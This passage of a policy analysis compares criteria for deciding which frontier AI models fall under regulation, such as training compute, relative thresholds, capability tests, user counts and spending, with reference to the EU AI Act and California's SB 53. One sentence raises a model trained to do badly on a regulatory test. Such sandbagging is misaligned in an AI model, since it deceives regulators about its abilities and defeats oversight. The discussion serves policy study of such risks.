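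One proposal is to lower the threshold when better data let developers achieve more with less compute. This works if everyone's data improve at a similar rate. If one developer has much better data than the rest, a threshold low enough to cover its model would also cover many weak models from others.

The defence of compute as a first filter works well for low-risk models above the threshold, because a later assessment can release them, but less well for risky models below it, which never reach that assessment. In the EU, the Commission can fill this gap by designating such a model if officials find out about it. California's SB 53 has no equivalent power. Whether a compute threshold is an adequate filter therefore depends heavily on the rest of the law.

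*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and recommends that policymakers start from the outcome they want. It also recommends having a way to change both a threshold's value and the metric it uses. The AI Act partly provides this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators.

### Other criteria and the data they need

Officials could use several other criteria alongside training compute or in place of it. Each needs different data.

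| Criterion | Data needed | Who holds them | When they exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute number | The model's cumulative compute | The developer | Estimate before training |
| Compute relative to the largest known run | The same, plus the size of the largest run anywhere | The developer and its competitors | Before training, but the threshold can move during the run |
| Capability tests | Scores under agreed conditions | The developer, or testers with access to the model | Partial results during training, full results after |
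| Number of users | Registered users and business customers | The developer and companies that resell access | After release |
| Revenue | Company accounts | The developer | After the financial year |
| Research spending | Costs of staff, chips and experiments for AI | The developer | Budget before, accounts after |

A relative threshold would keep pace with growth in training compute without a new law. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known run. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this would be 5 × 10^25. But the Grok 4 figure depends on a guess at utilisation, and the low estimate would put the threshold at 1.8 × 10^25. The informal online guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5 would put it at 1.3 × 10^26. A company's duties could then depend on which of these numbers officials believed, which few legislators would want.

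A leading developer could also influence the threshold by choosing whether to announce a very large run. Announcing it could raise the threshold above the developer's own smaller models, while keeping it secret could leave competitors with duties they would otherwise have escaped. Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall growth trend to reduce the effect of any single run. If the threshold had started at 5 × 10^25 in July 2025 and grown fivefold in a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^26, five times the threshold based on the largest known run. To choose between the two thresholds, the regulator would need confidential reports from every major developer, including those outside its jurisdiction.

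Capability tests are a more direct measure of what officials care about than compute is. Microsoft prefers them in the long run and asked the Commission to offer them as an optional alternative to compute. But developers who could choose would use the tests only when doing so removed a duty, so the option would do nothing about capable models below the threshold.

Scores also depend on the wording of questions, the software around the model and how long the model is allowed to reason. A developer might train its model to do badly on a regulatory test, or testers might fail to bring out one of the model's abilities. Combining many tests makes the result steadier, but Ho and colleagues could place a model on their scale only if it had results on at least four. An average can also hide the ability that matters. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse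 on one involving images. To assess dangerous abilities, a regulator would need separate tests of cyberattacks or biology. It would also need access to the finished model to confirm that the developer had tested the version it released.

The number of users indicates how widely a model's failures could spread. The EU already considers the number of business users when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Developers can easily count their own customers, but nobody can count the people running downloaded copies of an open model. A count of users also comes too late to prompt precautions during training. A threshold based on users would miss a model that a company uses only internally, or a dangerous model with only a few hundred users.

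Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold based on the cost of training a model, which measures much the same thing as compute but is harder to define. They estimate that the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that rate, a fixed dollar limit would take nearly eight years to allow ten times as much compute. The largest runs are growing far faster than that, so officials would still have to revise the limit.

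Revenue and research spending are measured across a whole company, so they don't show which of its models deserves attention. Unlike the revenue tests in California and New York, a test based on research spending would cover a well-funded laboratory that has sold nothing yet. It would also count the failed experiments and work on better methods that a compute total leaves out. But private companies rarely publish this spending, and a diversified company such as Google could argue for years about which engineers and chips count as AI research. Officials would need a standard definition and audited figures before using research spending to decide which companies have legal duties.
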